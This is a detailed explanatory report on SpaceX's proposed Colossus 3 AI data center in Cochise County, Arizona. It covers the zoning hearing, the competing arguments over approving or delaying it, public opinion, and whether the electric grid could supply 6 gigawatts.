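# SpaceX's proposed $50 billion AI campus near Willcox, Arizona (Colossus 3)

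## What SpaceX wants to build, and who decides

Colossus 3 is an AI data center that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, wants to build near Willcox in Cochise County, in southeastern Arizona. An AI data center consists of large buildings full of specialized chips used to train and run AI models, plus the equipment that powers and cools them. The finished campus would draw about 6 gigawatts from the public grid. It would be the largest data center in Arizona and one of the largest in the United States, according to Clara Migoya's Arizona Republic article *SpaceX proposes massive data center in Southern Arizona*. Before SpaceX can build, it needs a permit from the Cochise County Planning and Zoning Commission, a volunteer board. The commission scheduled its hearing for 9 December 2026, and as of 6 December it had not voted.

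SpaceX entered the AI business recently, acquiring Musk's AI company xAI, which makes the Grok models, earlier in 2026. By the third quarter, AI brought in more than half of its revenue, according to Reuters' *SpaceX plans over $74 billion investment in Texas, Arizona AI campuses* (2026). The same article reports that SpaceX announced two campuses on 12 November: one at Starbase, the Texas city around its launch site, for more than $24 billion, and one in Arizona for roughly $50 billion, by SpaceX's own estimate. Occhino's *Elon Musk's SpaceX is betting $74 billion on AI data centers* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the Texas campus would burn gas in its own power plant and, SpaceX says, take nothing from the public grid. The Arizona campus would buy its electricity through the local utilities, so it would share a grid with its neighbors.

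### The site and the buildings

The land lies along U.S. Highway 191 near the small community of Cochise, about 80 miles east of Tucson. It is next to the Apache Generating Station, a coal and natural gas power plant. Cochise County's *SU23-07; AEPCO Natural Gas Turbines* (2023), a review of new gas turbines for the plant, lists vacant land on all four sides of the 209-acre turbine property. The land is also close to the Willcox Playa, a dry lakebed where tens of thousands of sandhill cranes spend the winter and the Army tests electronics.

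*Cochise County Planning and Zoning Commission* (De Leon, 2026) is the fullest public account of the plan. Nicholas De Leon publishes the Tucson Daily Brief, a local news site that uses an AI model to draft reports from county filings. He edits the drafts. The numbers in those filings come from SpaceX. The county has said that nobody independently verified the details of the original application, according to *SpaceX is behind a proposed 6-gigawatt data center near Willcox* (De Leon, 2026), published in early November.

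SpaceX wants to build up to nine single-story computing buildings of about 493,000 square feet each, which together would cover roughly 100 acres. It would build them in four phases starting in April 2027, less than five months after the hearing. The buildings would be 38 feet 8 inches tall, above the county's 30-foot limit, so SpaceX has asked to build up to 40 feet, and up to 80 feet for cooling equipment and water tanks. It has also asked to cover half the site, where the rules allow a quarter, and to build around the clock. The buildings alone would take up much less than a quarter of the land, and the extra coverage would leave room for everything around them, including a very large set of batteries. SpaceX plans a dry cooling system, which removes heat with air and sealed loops of liquid and evaporates no water.

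News reports often mix up gigawatts and gigawatt-hours. A gigawatt, which equals 1,000 megawatts, is a rate of electricity use. A gigawatt-hour is the energy a one-gigawatt load uses in an hour. With all four phases built, the campus would draw about 6 gigawatts and have about 24 gigawatt-hours of batteries, which could carry the whole load for about four hours when fully charged. If the campus ran at full load all year, it would use about 52,600 gigawatt-hours.

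Occhino cites the Phoenix public radio station KJZZ, which reported that 6 gigawatts is nearly two-thirds of the highest demand ever recorded by Arizona Public Service, a utility that serves about 1.5 million homes and businesses. The Arizona Republic put the load at about 2.5 times that of all the data centers in Maricopa County, the Phoenix area, combined, a comparison De Leon repeats.

SpaceX proposes no power plant on the Arizona site, but it lists standby gas generators of about 10 megawatts per building. Across nine buildings, that comes to about 90 megawatts, or 1.5 percent of the full load. This fits the generators' stated purpose of keeping critical services running, but it is too little to keep the computing going. SpaceX also says it can cut its power use when the grid is under strain.

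### How the site grew

The October application covered about 747 acres on 31 parcels, all next to the power plant. Arizona Electric Power Cooperative (AEPCO), which runs the plant, owned about 400 of those acres. Southline Transmission, a power-line company, owned the other 348 or so. The county described this land to neighbors in its notice of the hearing on 5 November.

On 30 November SpaceX replaced the application with one for about 1,351 acres on 51 parcels, about 80 percent more land than before. The new application adds 19 neighboring parcels totaling about 397 acres. SpaceX already owned about 33 of those acres and had the rest under contract. The application also adds a 206-acre parcel on the west side of the highway, which was under contract too and would be used only for construction staging and workers' parking.

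The layout changed along with the acreage. SpaceX now plans to group the nine computing buildings on about 797 acres in the northern part of the site, with none on Southline's land. The 797 acres consist of AEPCO's 400 acres and the 19 added parcels, so about half of the land for the main buildings is outside the area in the county's notice. County planners propose to apply the permit to the original 747 acres at first and let staff add land later without another commission vote.

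### How the proposal became public

The October application listed Tombstone Resources LLC as the applicant and did not name SpaceX. Residents learned of SpaceX's involvement at a community meeting a few days later. *SpaceX asks Cochise County to keep its Dec. 9 data center hearing* (De Leon, 2026) describes SpaceX's 24 November letter to the commission, which states that Tombstone Resources is "a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX" and that SpaceX "will build, own and operate the campus." The replacement application names SpaceX as the applicant and Tombstone Resources as the applicant of record. Sheila McCorkle, SpaceX's vice president for Starship legal, signed both the letter and the new application.

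The main events ran as follows, all in 2026:

- 30 October: Tombstone Resources files for a permit. (SpaceX's later paperwork refers to a version filed on 2 November.)
- 4 November: SpaceX tells residents at a community meeting that it is the company behind the project.
- 5 November: The county issues its notice of the hearing, for 747 acres.
- 12 November: SpaceX announces the Arizona and Starbase campuses together.
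- 19 November: Arizona Attorney General Kris Mayes asks the commission to wait until state and federal agencies finish their reviews.
- 24 November: SpaceX asks the commission to keep the hearing date. The county's three elected supervisors vote to send Mayes a reply of their own.
- 25 or 26 November: Musk names the campus Colossus 3.
- 27 November: The deadline passes for written comments to go into the commission's hearing packet.
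- 30 November: SpaceX submits the 175-page replacement application. The two power cooperatives answer questions from Mayes by letter.
- 1 December: The supervisors approve the final text of their reply to Mayes.
- 2 December: News comes out that county planners recommend approval, with 13 conditions.
- 3 December: The county adds the replacement application to the hearing packet. Mayes had scheduled a town hall at Cochise Elementary School for the same evening.
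- 9 December: The date set for the commission's hearing, at 2 p.m. in Bisbee, the county seat, and online.

The replacement application came three days after the comment deadline, so the comments that arrived in time for the packet were very likely about the smaller site.

Reports disagree about when the campus was named. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026) gives 27 November, which is too late, because The Phoenix Focal's *Musk's SpaceX names Arizona AI supercomputer 'Colossus 3'* (2026) used the name in its headline on 26 November. De Leon's report on SpaceX's letter, from the early afternoon of 25 November, does not use the name, which is weak evidence that Musk had not announced it yet. The "3" refers to the campus being third in the line of Colossus data centers that SpaceX took over with xAI.

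### How a cooperative buys and sells power

The campus would be a customer of Sulphur Springs Valley Electric Cooperative (SSVEC), a utility owned by its customers, who are called members. SSVEC buys electricity wholesale, delivers it over local lines and bills its members at retail rates, which have to cover the cost of the power and the lines. Any money left over belongs to the members, and the cooperative can return it as "capital credits" or use it to hold rates down. If a very large customer doesn't cover the costs it causes, the other members have to.

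AEPCO generates power, buys more from other producers, and transmits it to local cooperatives. According to Cochise County's *Docket SU 23-26 (Cochise Stronghold Solar)* (2023), a review of a nearby solar farm, AEPCO sends power from the 625-megawatt Apache plant to six of these cooperatives, which have customers in Arizona, California and New Mexico. The campus next door would need nearly ten times Apache's output. SpaceX told the commission that it and AEPCO would buy wholesale power from across the Western grid, and that Apache has no direct contract to serve the campus. The location presumably appeals to SpaceX more for the transmission equipment around the plant than for the plant itself.

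SSVEC, AEPCO and SpaceX's subsidiary are still negotiating the electric service agreement, the contract that would set the price and terms of the campus's electric service. SSVEC cannot serve the campus until the Arizona Corporation Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, approves the agreement.

### What the county permit is

Zoning rules divide land into districts and list what owners may build in each. County staff can approve a listed use themselves. Cochise County's *Special Use Application* (2025) describes a "special use" as one that "potentially could generate greater impacts than uses permitted in a zoning district." The commission must judge each special use at a public hearing. SpaceX's request is case SU26-22.

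Cochise County had no rules specifically for data centers until this year. In March its development director proposed a definition and a set of standards in *Docket R-26-01 (Data Centers)* (McLachlan, 2026), citing the rapid growth of large data centers in Arizona and nationwide. Her draft required special use approval in rural, general business, light industrial and heavy industrial districts, so a developer would need a hearing even on land zoned for a power plant. Many residents who commented opposed data centers themselves, but none opposed having rules for them, according to the staff memo for the supervisors' April hearing (Cochise County, 2026). The county's data center rules now limit construction hours to 6 a.m. to 7 p.m. on weekdays, and SpaceX wants the commission to lift that limit.

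Planners score a special use request on 10 points, including traffic, water, the surrounding land and public opinion. They found that SpaceX's request meets six points and partly meets two, and that the other two don't apply because the state is responsible for the highway (De Leon, 2026, *County planners recommend approving SpaceX's Cochise data center, with 13 conditions*). The commission doesn't have to follow their advice. It can grant the permit with or without conditions, refuse it, or postpone the decision by continuing the hearing another day.

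The permit is one of several approvals that SpaceX needs, and different bodies hold the others:

| Question | Who decides |
|---|---|
| May the campus go on this land, and on what conditions? (special use permit) | The commission; the supervisors, if someone appeals |
| Who pays for roads, emergency services and similar costs? (development agreement) | SpaceX and the supervisors, by contract |
| What does the power cost, and on what terms? (electric service agreement) | SpaceX's subsidiary, SSVEC and AEPCO negotiate; the Corporation Commission approves or rejects |
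| When can the grid serve each phase? | SSVEC and AEPCO |
| May SpaceX clear land and put up buildings? | The county, through land-clearing, floodplain and building permits |
| May trucks enter from U.S. 191? | The Arizona Department of Transportation |
| Are dust and stormwater under control? | The state environmental agency |

Commission approval would therefore not be enough to start construction, and it would not settle the price or supply of electricity. If the commission rejected the project, it could not go ahead on this site unless the supervisors reversed the decision. The supervisors would also have a second say through the development agreement, which the planners' conditions would require before the first building permit.

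The supervisors, Tom Crosby, Kathleen Gomez and Frank Antenori, told Mayes in a letter that they were giving her request for a delay "no more consideration than any other letter from a private citizen" who lives outside the county (De Leon, 2026, *Cochise supervisors vote 3-0 to tell Mayes her SpaceX data center letter*). Before sending it, they cut a sentence about the county's responsibility to weigh the project's economic benefits. The final letter is about how much weight the attorney general's request deserves, and it doesn't show how any of the three would vote on the campus if an appeal reached them.

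## The case for approving the campus now

Supporters of Colossus 3 argue that the campus would pay for itself and leave its neighbors better off. They also argue that the commission would gain nothing by waiting for state and federal agencies, which will review the project anyway. Supporters need both arguments, because a commissioner could accept the one about timing and still vote no on 9 December.

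### A campus that pays its own way

SpaceX argues that existing customers would not end up subsidizing the campus. It estimates in its application that the campus needs about $3.6 billion of grid upgrades over the four phases, including about $0.5 billion in the first. SpaceX would pay for this equipment and the cooperatives would own it. According to De Leon's summary of the company's 24 November letter to the commission, the proposed electric service agreement would also require SpaceX to pay for its electricity, prepay for the upgrades and post financial security before it receives any power. If SpaceX prepays, the cooperatives don't have to borrow to build equipment for a single customer, and they could draw on the security if SpaceX stopped paying.

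Riley Trettle, who heads SpaceX's energy and supercomputer department, told a community meeting that the campus would lower residents' electricity bills, cut property taxes by 20 percent and create about 1,000 permanent jobs, as Occhino reports from the Arizona Daily Star. SpaceX wrote on X on 25 November that SSVEC's residential rates "may decrease by up to 40%." That is the top of the 10 to 40 percent range in its application.

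The same post included promises of "no gas plant" and "no industrial water use." The Texas campus, by contrast, received a state air permit for 35 gas turbines on 16 November. The Arizona campus would use dry cooling, and SpaceX expects it to use 7 to 10 acre-feet of water a year once finished, mostly for drinking and restrooms.

Frank Antenori, who chairs the county's Board of Supervisors, has made a local version of this case. In The Phoenix Focal's *Cochise County Chair* (2026), he recalls that he didn't believe it when he first heard SpaceX was interested in the county, and adds, "now it's looking pretty good." He said SpaceX had met several of the county's concerns by promising to pay for the grid upgrades, use no groundwater and follow the county's dark-sky rules, which limit light pollution. (His version of the water promise is broader than what planners propose to require. Their conditions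 would ban groundwater for cooling but allow it for drinking water and restrooms.)

Antenori also expects the campus to help people who don't work in technology. He said people straight out of high school could fill about half of the 1,000 permanent jobs, and that the campus would lead to 1,500 secondary jobs. He expects it to bring in money for schools, hospital districts and fire districts. Antenori would be one of the three people deciding any appeal, and his view of the campus is clearer from these remarks than from the supervisors' letter to Mayes.

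### SpaceX's argument against a delay

SpaceX wrote its seven-page letter in response to Mayes, who had asked the commission five days earlier to wait for the state and federal reviews. The company asked the commission to "keep the December 9 public hearing on the calendar" and judge the request on its merits.

SpaceX argues that the project would still need many other approvals after the vote. The commission decides only whether the campus can go ahead, where, and on what conditions. The power supply still needs the Corporation Commission's approval. Before SpaceX can clear or grade any land, the county must issue a land-clearing permit, accept a drainage report and issue any floodplain permit the work requires. The company also needs a state transportation permit for the construction entrance on U.S. 191 and the state environmental agency's approval of its dust and stormwater plans. It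 then needs building permits before any building can go up. SpaceX concludes that postponing the hearing would only delay these approvals.

That conclusion is right about approvals that have to wait for the commission. The Phoenix Focal reports that the county can't negotiate a binding development agreement, and SpaceX can't seek a building permit, until the commission approves the land use. The county already treated permits this way in August 2022, when the commission voted 7-0 to let a landowner open guest lodging. Two days later, county staff reminded the landowner in a memo, *Docket SU-22-15 (Rooster Ridge Guest Lodging)* (2022), that the vote was only "to authorize you to apply for the appropriate permits." The conclusion doesn't apply to the electric service agreement, which SpaceX and the cooperatives are already negotiating without a county permit.

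A few months matter to SpaceX because it wants to start building in April, and county officials estimated in November that the whole process could finish by April or May. Even if everything goes to plan, that leaves little or no spare time, so a postponed hearing would probably mean a later start.

In place of a delay, SpaceX offered to accept conditions on the permit:

- **Emergencies:** SpaceX would pay to carry out all six recommendations that the county's Local Emergency Planning Committee adopted on 12 November. They include training for local responders, an emergency plan for the site's particular hazards and an agreement under which a nearby fire district would protect the site.
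- **Traffic:** An outside reviewer would check the traffic study at SpaceX's expense. SpaceX would also settle with the county and the state transportation department which roads need improving, and by when.
- **Water:** SpaceX backs permit terms that would bind it to its water promises for as long as the campus operates, with a way of checking that it complies.
- **Fort Huachuca:** SpaceX would consult the Army post, including the Electronic Proving Ground that runs the tests at the playa, and would deal with any written concerns before the first building permit.

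The exact wording of these offers is hard to determine. The letter cites "Section 8" for the conditions, but Section 8 of the copy SpaceX posted online is about jobs. SpaceX labeled that copy "letter only," so the conditions may be in an attachment. De Leon asked the company to clarify.

SpaceX argues that the commission wouldn't have to judge whether the grid can carry 6 gigawatts, because the two cooperatives would decide when the system is ready to serve each phase. De Leon reports that county planners proposed similar conditions. SpaceX would need letters from both cooperatives before each phase stating how much power is available, and no phase could connect until the cooperatives confirmed the supply. If the power for a later phase never came, SpaceX would be the one left with land and buildings it couldn't use.

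SpaceX also presented the hearing as a chance for the public to speak. "We're asking the Commission to keep it and let residents be heard," it wrote on X. It said it had mailed postcards about the project to nearly 51,000 addresses in the county on 23 November, and it promised more meetings, including some in Willcox. The postcards went out four days before the deadline for written comments, so residents who first heard of the project that way had little time to get a letter into the hearing packet, though they could still speak on 9 December.

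### The supervisors' reply to the attorney general

The supervisors were already in a dispute with Mayes when she wrote to the commission. In July, after Aluminum Dynamics dropped plans for a recycling plant in Benson, in Cochise County, the supervisors asked the county attorney to look into whether Mayes had "exceeded her authority" by getting involved in local development projects. The county then requested records from her office, which says it handed over everything except what the law allows it to withhold. On 24 November the supervisors voted 3-0 to let the county attorney sue for the records, with help from the Goldwater Institute, a Phoenix think tank. At the same meeting they voted to have staff draft a reply to her letter about SpaceX.

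The supervisors approved their final reply to Attorney General Mayes 3-0 on 1 December. De Leon reports that they began by writing that state law gives counties, not the attorney general, the power to decide how people use land. They said the county would follow its usual process and schedule, and objected that Mayes' letter "does not contain a single legal reference or citation of authority." If they are right about the law, the commission could refuse her request, but it could also choose to wait.

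The supervisors' reason for not waiting is similar to SpaceX's. They wrote that the permit "will be the beginning, not the end, of the process," and that state and federal agencies would review the project afterward. They think asking for expert studies first puts "the cart before the horse."

At the meeting, Antenori listed the steps that would follow an approval, in order. The county and SpaceX would negotiate a contract. The state would consider a permit and a traffic study for access to U.S. 191, then permits for air quality, hazardous materials and water. Building permits would come last, after outside experts had checked the plans against the county's rules on construction, light and noise. Antenori expected all this to take months, and he said the county was going no faster or slower than it would for anyone else.

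Kathleen Gomez, another supervisor, said that approval would not make the campus "a done deal." Environmental, water and wildlife reviews would come later, she said, and the project could be stopped along the way. She also cited the data center rules that the supervisors adopted in the spring, which require an operator that shuts down to remove everything at its own expense. If both points hold, the county could recover from approving the campus too early, which is probably the best reason to vote before the reviews are finished.

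The county can also say that it prepared for a proposal like this one months before SpaceX applied. The commission held a work session on data centers in January and a joint one with the supervisors in February, according to Cochise County's staff slides, *Zoning Text Amendment Public Hearing* (2026).

The supervisors' last argument is that "any unwarranted delay" would "cause real-world harm to working people in the area." They cited SpaceX's estimates of 5,500 construction jobs at the peak and about 1,000 permanent ones. In their draft, they described the area as economically distressed, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Cochise County to Arizona AG* (2026). Each month of delay would postpone a month of wages if the campus is built either way, and the county would get none of the jobs if the delay led SpaceX to build elsewhere.

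Much of the rest of the letter is about Mayes herself. The supervisors noted that she had lost Cochise County by more than 10 percentage points in November's election, and that in August she had called for a statewide pause on new data centers. They questioned whether she wanted a postponement to help the commission make an informed decision or "for personal political gain." They also asked her to answer six questions in writing:

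- Why was she holding a town hall in the county on 3 December, and would she give the county what people said there for its official record?
- How did taking a side before the hearing fit with a fair process, public participation and the rights of property owners?
- Before writing, had her office talked to the state's environmental and water agencies, Fort Huachuca, the two cooperatives or the Corporation Commission?
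- Did she want the delay so that a statewide pause could take effect first, or did she plan to use the threat of a lawsuit to stop the project?
- How many times had her office asked a local board to delay a data center hearing?
- Would she tell people not to harass the commission's volunteer members?

All six are about Mayes' conduct and plans, not the campus. The third matters most to the commission's decision. If her office hadn't spoken to those agencies, she may have asked the commission to wait without knowing when their reviews would finish or what they would cover.

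Fifteen people spoke at the meeting, and nearly all criticized the letter or the supervisors, or raised concerns about the data center. Two urged the supervisors to send the letter. When the first speaker claimed that supervisors had signed secrecy agreements, Antenori said that nobody on the board had.

### Other supporters

The three state lawmakers whose district includes Cochise County went further than SpaceX, which had by then volunteered several conditions of its own. Representatives Lupe Diaz and Gail Griffin and Senator David Gowan, of Legislative District 19, asked the commission to approve the project as submitted and not to make the approval wait on other agencies.

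Benson's mayor, Joe Konrad, and its city manager, Greg Volker, also wrote in favor, as did the Southeast Arizona Economic Development Group. De Leon lists their support without giving their reasons. The City of Willcox, the nearest of these places to the site, told the county that it "is not opposed to the proposal," but attached requests about public meetings, water and community benefits.

These supporters are a small share of the people who wrote in. The county's files contain 216 pages of letters in favor and 2,672 pages of letters against.

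### The facts this case depends on

The argument that the campus would be good for the county needs these claims to be true:

- The cooperatives can find and deliver 6 gigawatts without making electricity less reliable for their other customers.
- SpaceX's payments would cover every cost the campus imposes on the grid, with enough left over to lower other customers' bills.
- Dry cooling would work at this scale and in this climate while using almost no water.
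- The job estimates are realistic, local people would get many of the jobs, and new tax revenue would exceed new public costs.
- Conditions on the permit could keep the effects on neighbors, wildlife and Army testing at a tolerable level.
- SpaceX has the money to finish what it starts and would keep its promises.

The argument for voting now is also sound only if the later reviews could still stop or change the campus after the commission approved it, and if their findings would not have changed the commission's decision about whether and where to allow it.

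## The case for waiting, refusing or asking for more

People who object to a quick approval of Colossus 3 want different things, though news reports tend to treat them all as opponents of the campus. Some want the commission to delay its vote until it knows more, some want it to reject the campus outright, and others could accept the campus if SpaceX made its promises enforceable. Attorney General Kris Mayes has added to the confusion, because since August she has asked for a delay, binding terms and a temporary statewide ban on new data centers.

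### Waiting for the reviews

Mayes made the main case for a delay in her 19 November letter to the commission. She began with electricity, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Mayes Urges Cochise County to Halt SpaceX Data Center Vote* (2026). The campus would need 1.5 gigawatts when it starts up, 62 percent more than all the generation AEPCO owns or has under contract. She wrote that SpaceX hadn't explained how it would supply the additional 4.5 gigawatts needed at full load.

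She objected that SpaceX's estimate of 7 to 10 acre-feet of water a year leaves out the water used to generate the campus's power. By her figures, a one-gigawatt gas plant running nonstop withdraws 3.6 to 6.8 million gallons a day. Ten acre-feet is about 3.3 million gallons, so one such plant would withdraw more in a day than SpaceX expects the campus to use in a year. But a plant can return part of the water it withdraws, and that water could come from far outside Willcox.

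Mayes also pointed out that SpaceX would keep about 6,150 Tesla Megapacks, very large battery units, on land outside any fire district. She asked the county to commission an independent traffic study and plan road upgrades before construction, and she raised the effects on wintering cranes and the military. The conditions SpaceX offered five days later address much of what she said about fire and traffic, but not her questions about power and water.

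The best reason to wait is that no later review will decide whether a 6-gigawatt campus belongs beside the Willcox Playa, which is the question before the commission. The remaining reviews cover narrower matters, such as the highway entrance or the power contract. If one of them turned up something that would have changed the commissioners' minds, they would already have voted.

Residents have made a simpler version of the argument. One speaker told the supervisors on 24 November that nobody had independently studied the campus's effects on the ground, the environment or the water (De Leon, *Cochise supervisors to answer attorney general's call*, 2026). Another resident, Jay Meyer, called third-party impact assessments "a no brainer" (The Phoenix Focal, *Cochise County Board Rebuffs Attorney General's Call*, 2026). The county posted the hearing documents only a week before the vote, and some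 residents said they hadn't had time to read them.

The commission can't wait for every approval, because some can't come until it has voted. Mayes' fallback request avoids this problem. De Leon reports that if the commission does approve the permit, she wants it not to take effect, and the county to issue no building permits, until SpaceX has every state and federal approval. SpaceX could start seeking those approvals right away, and its neighbors wouldn't have to live through the construction of a campus that might never get its power.

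County planners' conditions are less strict than Mayes' and would hold back only each phase's connection to the grid. Hers may be too strict in one respect. SpaceX plans four phases, and if "every" approval includes those for the last phase, the first buildings could wait years for permits that have nothing to do with them. The commission could avoid that by applying her condition one phase at a time.

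### The statewide pause

The supervisors suspect that Mayes wants more than a delay, and her statements give them some reason to. On 31 August she called for a halt to the approval and construction of new data centers, especially the largest AI ones, until Arizona has a plan for managing the industry's growth. In her office's *Attorney General Mayes Calls for Statewide Pause on Data Centers*, she cited rising electricity bills, a federal cut of almost 30 percent in Arizona's supply of Colorado River water, and an Arizona State University study that found data centers can warm their surroundings by as much as four degrees Fahrenheit.

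If dry cooling works as SpaceX says, Colossus 3 would avoid most of the cooling water use that worried her in August. Her concern about heat is harder to dismiss, since she raised it specifically about data centers that cool with air.

Mayes can't impose a pause herself, because that would take a vote of the state legislature, which returns in January, the Phoenix television station ABC15 reported. At her town hall in Cochise on 3 December, she said lawmakers would see a proposal this session, which her office would help draft and she would support (De Leon, 2026, *At Cochise town hall, Mayes says she'll help write a bill*). Delaying the commission's vote by even a month or two would therefore push it into the session, when lawmakers may be debating a temporary ban on such projects.

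That doesn't weaken her questions about the campus, but it means SpaceX could lose more than time if there is a delay. Voting on 9 December might not protect the company either, because a pause on construction could apply to a project that already has its county permit, depending on how lawmakers write the bill.

Mayes told the town hall that she is "not flatly opposed to data centers." When a man in the audience said state law lets counties decide what people build and where, she agreed, adding that the state still enforces its other laws. On the radio that morning, she had said an initial approval was "within the county's right." She and the supervisors agree on who decides, and the dispute is over whether the commission should use its power now. One resident asked her to seek a court order to stop the vote, and she didn't say whether she would.

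### The older dispute with the supervisors

The bad feeling between Mayes and the supervisors began before SpaceX applied. In December 2025 her office opened an inquiry into the planning commission in Benson, a city in Cochise County, according to the Tucson television station KGUN 9. The commission had approved a permit in November 2024 for Aluminum Dynamics, which wanted to turn scrap aluminum into ingots. People complained that the meeting's agenda hadn't adequately described the project, a possible violation of Arizona's open meeting law.

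Aluminum Dynamics later dropped the plant, which led the supervisors to order their July investigation of Mayes. This sequence explains why they saw her SpaceX letter as a second attempt to interfere with a development in the county, though it doesn't show that her inquiry drove the company away.

De Leon reports that, according to Supervisor Kathleen Gomez, the records the county may sue over include those of meetings between Mayes' office and the state water and environmental agencies. The county agreed by email around 2 October to work with the Goldwater Institute on the matter, four weeks before SpaceX's subsidiary filed its application.

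When the supervisors complained about Mayes' SpaceX letter, her office replied that they should be "seeking information and answers" for residents. The commission can't judge from either side's conduct in the older dispute whether the campus would have enough power or water.

### Refusing the permit

Residents who want the commission to reject the campus argue that it is wrong for this place, whatever commitments SpaceX signs. Their best evidence comes from the county's planners, who recommend approval but wrote that the campus is so large that its dust and noise "are incapable of being fully mitigated," especially during construction. A commissioner could reasonably treat that as grounds for refusal, particularly as SpaceX also wants exceptions to the county's limits on height, land coverage and construction hours.

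Some people object to the size of the campus. One resident told the supervisors on 24 November that they had promised new data centers would be no bigger than 200 to 400 megawatts. Colossus 3 would be 15 to 30 times that size. The supervisors didn't respond to her at the meeting, so hers is the only account of the promise. Several speakers at the town hall said the county didn't write its data center rules for anything this big.

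At the town hall, one resident said that the ground had sunk more than four feet since 2010, that the area had earth fissures and that U.S. 191 couldn't handle the traffic, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Arizona AG Demands Binding SpaceX Promises* (2026). At an earlier meeting in Sierra Vista, residents complained about energy and water use, noise, air quality and harm to wildlife, as Davis (2026) reported in *Southern Arizona residents blast SpaceX data center proposal*.

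Tara Clayton, who lives in Cochise County, is the organizing director of Rural Arizona Engagement, a group that organizes rural residents and opposes the campus. In The Phoenix Focal's *SpaceX's $50 Billion Data Center Plan for Cochise County Draws Community Pushback* (2026), she questioned whether SpaceX's promised benefits were accurate and worried about what "the chemicals that might be involved in this facility" could do to the water supply and wildlife. She didn't offer evidence that chemicals would escape, but it is fair to ask which ones would be used and whether they could escape, since the campus would have sealed cooling loops and thousands of large batteries.

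The group belonged to the coalition that defeated a large data center project in Pinal County, southeast of Phoenix, over the summer. In November, voters sided against data centers in 37 of 38 local ballot contests with complete counts, according to Occhino. None of those contests was about Colossus 3, since SpaceX's subsidiary applied only four days before the election. The tally also probably overstates how unpopular data centers are elsewhere, because places where people have already organized against them are more likely to hold such votes.

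### What the comments show about county opinion

De Leon reports that the county received more than 1,000 comments, and its staff described the response as "overwhelmingly opposed." The letters against the campus fill 2,672 pages, about 12 times the 216 pages in favor.

Page counts are a poor measure of opinion, because one person can attach a 50-page study to a letter while another writes three lines, and identical form letters add pages but little thought. The comments are a better guide, but commenters choose to write, and people who feel threatened by a project usually have more reason to do so than people who mildly like it. SpaceX mailed postcards to nearly 51,000 addresses, and even if every comment came from a different one, no comment came from about 98 percent of them.

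The petition figures have similar problems. *Stop the Apache Station Data Center in Cochise County*, an online petition to the commission and the supervisors, had 2,933 signatures in early November, about two weeks after it began. By early December, someone had said at a public meeting that 8,000 people had signed a petition against the campus. The online petition was written on behalf of "residents and property owners" of the county, but a signature count alone can't show how many signers are either.

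Nearly 300 people came to the town hall, Mendoza (2026) reported in *Cochise County residents voice opposition to proposed SpaceX data center*. Most of the more than 40 speakers opposed the project, but the host was an official who had asked for a delay, so the event was likely to attract people who agreed with her.

This is good evidence that many people in the county strongly oppose the campus, and that they far outnumber the people who care enough to support it in public. It can't show what most residents think, and neither can the November election. Mayes lost the county by more than 10 points after calling for a pause on data centers, but voters had many other reasons to vote for or against her.

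The commission doesn't decide by popular vote. Planners listed public input among the points that the request meets. Given the comments, they were presumably assessing whether the public had a chance to be heard, not whether people liked the project.

### Approving on firmer terms

The City of Willcox, which doesn't oppose the campus, takes the most moderate position of anyone asking for more. It wants public meetings in Willcox, which SpaceX has promised, and a written agreement on what the community would get. It also wants SpaceX to pay for cuts in nearby farm pumping equal to twice the campus's water use.

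Davis reports in *Residents seek binding pledges on SpaceX data center near Willcox* that residents at the town hall called for binding pledges on water, power and jobs. Several wanted proof that dry cooling would work at this scale. Mayes, who used to sit on the Corporation Commission, told them that regulating utilities had taught her "you better get it in writing." She said her staff had met with SpaceX by video two days earlier and hadn't received all the answers they needed. She wanted the company to take questions at a public meeting, as utility executives did under oath when she was a regulator.

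Her example was Riverview, a dairy that pumps groundwater near Willcox. Under an $11 million settlement with her office in January, the dairy is paying to replace neighbors' dried-up wells and agreed to take 2,000 acres out of irrigated farming over 12 years. The deal shows a large company can accept specific, enforceable duties. But it came after the wells had gone dry, which is a good argument for settling terms with SpaceX before it builds.

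Mayes said she didn't believe any of SpaceX's promises were in an enforceable agreement. If the commission adopts the planners' 13 conditions, some of those promises would become enforceable. SpaceX told De Leon before the town hall that it supports making its water promises "enforceable conditions." The company and its critics therefore agree that the water terms should be binding, but they still have to settle the details.

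The campus would rely largely on solar and wind power, a utility executive said in Davis' *SpaceX data center near Willcox eyes solar, wind power, utility executive says*. But a utility chief executive said in Davis' *Utility CEO* that SpaceX won't put a commitment to renewable energy in the power deal. A company may have good reasons not to lock in its power sources years ahead, but residents who support the campus because they expect it to run on solar and wind would be relying on a forecast.

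Some people want terms that go well beyond the project's direct effects. Mayes suggested on the radio that SpaceX could pay for more state troopers or higher teacher pay, and asked whether it would buy out homeowners near the site. A woman who rescues horses less than two miles away asked at the town hall, "How will they protect those of us that truly live here?"

SpaceX has the most reason to agree to these demands before it has a permit. The county would keep some bargaining power after an approval, because SpaceX would still need the development agreement. Willcox and the site's neighbors would have less, because they wouldn't be parties to that agreement. Unless they get terms of their own, they would depend on the supervisors to ask for what they want and to enforce it.

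## Whether the grid can supply 6 gigawatts

The terms that Willcox and the site's neighbors want would matter little if SpaceX couldn't get the electricity to run the campus. SpaceX plans to buy it through the two cooperatives, but De Leon's summary of the company's 24 November letter doesn't mention a specific supplier. The first phase, at 1.5 gigawatts, looks achievable with purchased power and fairly modest upgrades. Reaching 6 gigawatts would take new transmission lines and very probably new power plants somewhere in the West.

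### How large the load is

AI data centers run day and night, though rarely at their maximum. If Colossus 3 averaged 80 percent of full load, it would use about 42 million megawatt-hours a year (6,000 megawatts × 8,760 hours × 0.8). KJZZ said 6 gigawatts could power 4.5 million homes, according to Voltgrid News. The station also said 6 gigawatts is nearly two-thirds of Arizona Public Service's record peak demand, which seems inconsistent with the first figure because that utility has only about 1.5 million customers.

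Both can be right. The figure for homes works out to about 1.3 kilowatts each, roughly a home's average use over a year. The utility hit its peak this summer, when air conditioners were running across its territory and businesses were drawing power too. The peak is the better guide to whether the grid can supply the campus, because utilities need enough plants and lines for the hour of highest demand each year, and the campus would normally be running in that hour.

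Mayes says the campus would need close to 20 percent of Arizona's current generating capacity, as Davis reported in *Mayes says SpaceX data center could put Arizona's energy supply at risk* (2026). That implies a state total of a little over 30 gigawatts. The campus's share of the energy would be higher than its share of the capacity, because most power plants sit idle or run at part load for much of the year. If Arizona's plants average 40 to 45 percent of their maximum output, a reasonable assumption, the campus would use 35 to 40 percent as much electricity as they all generate, though it wouldn't have to buy all of it in Arizona.

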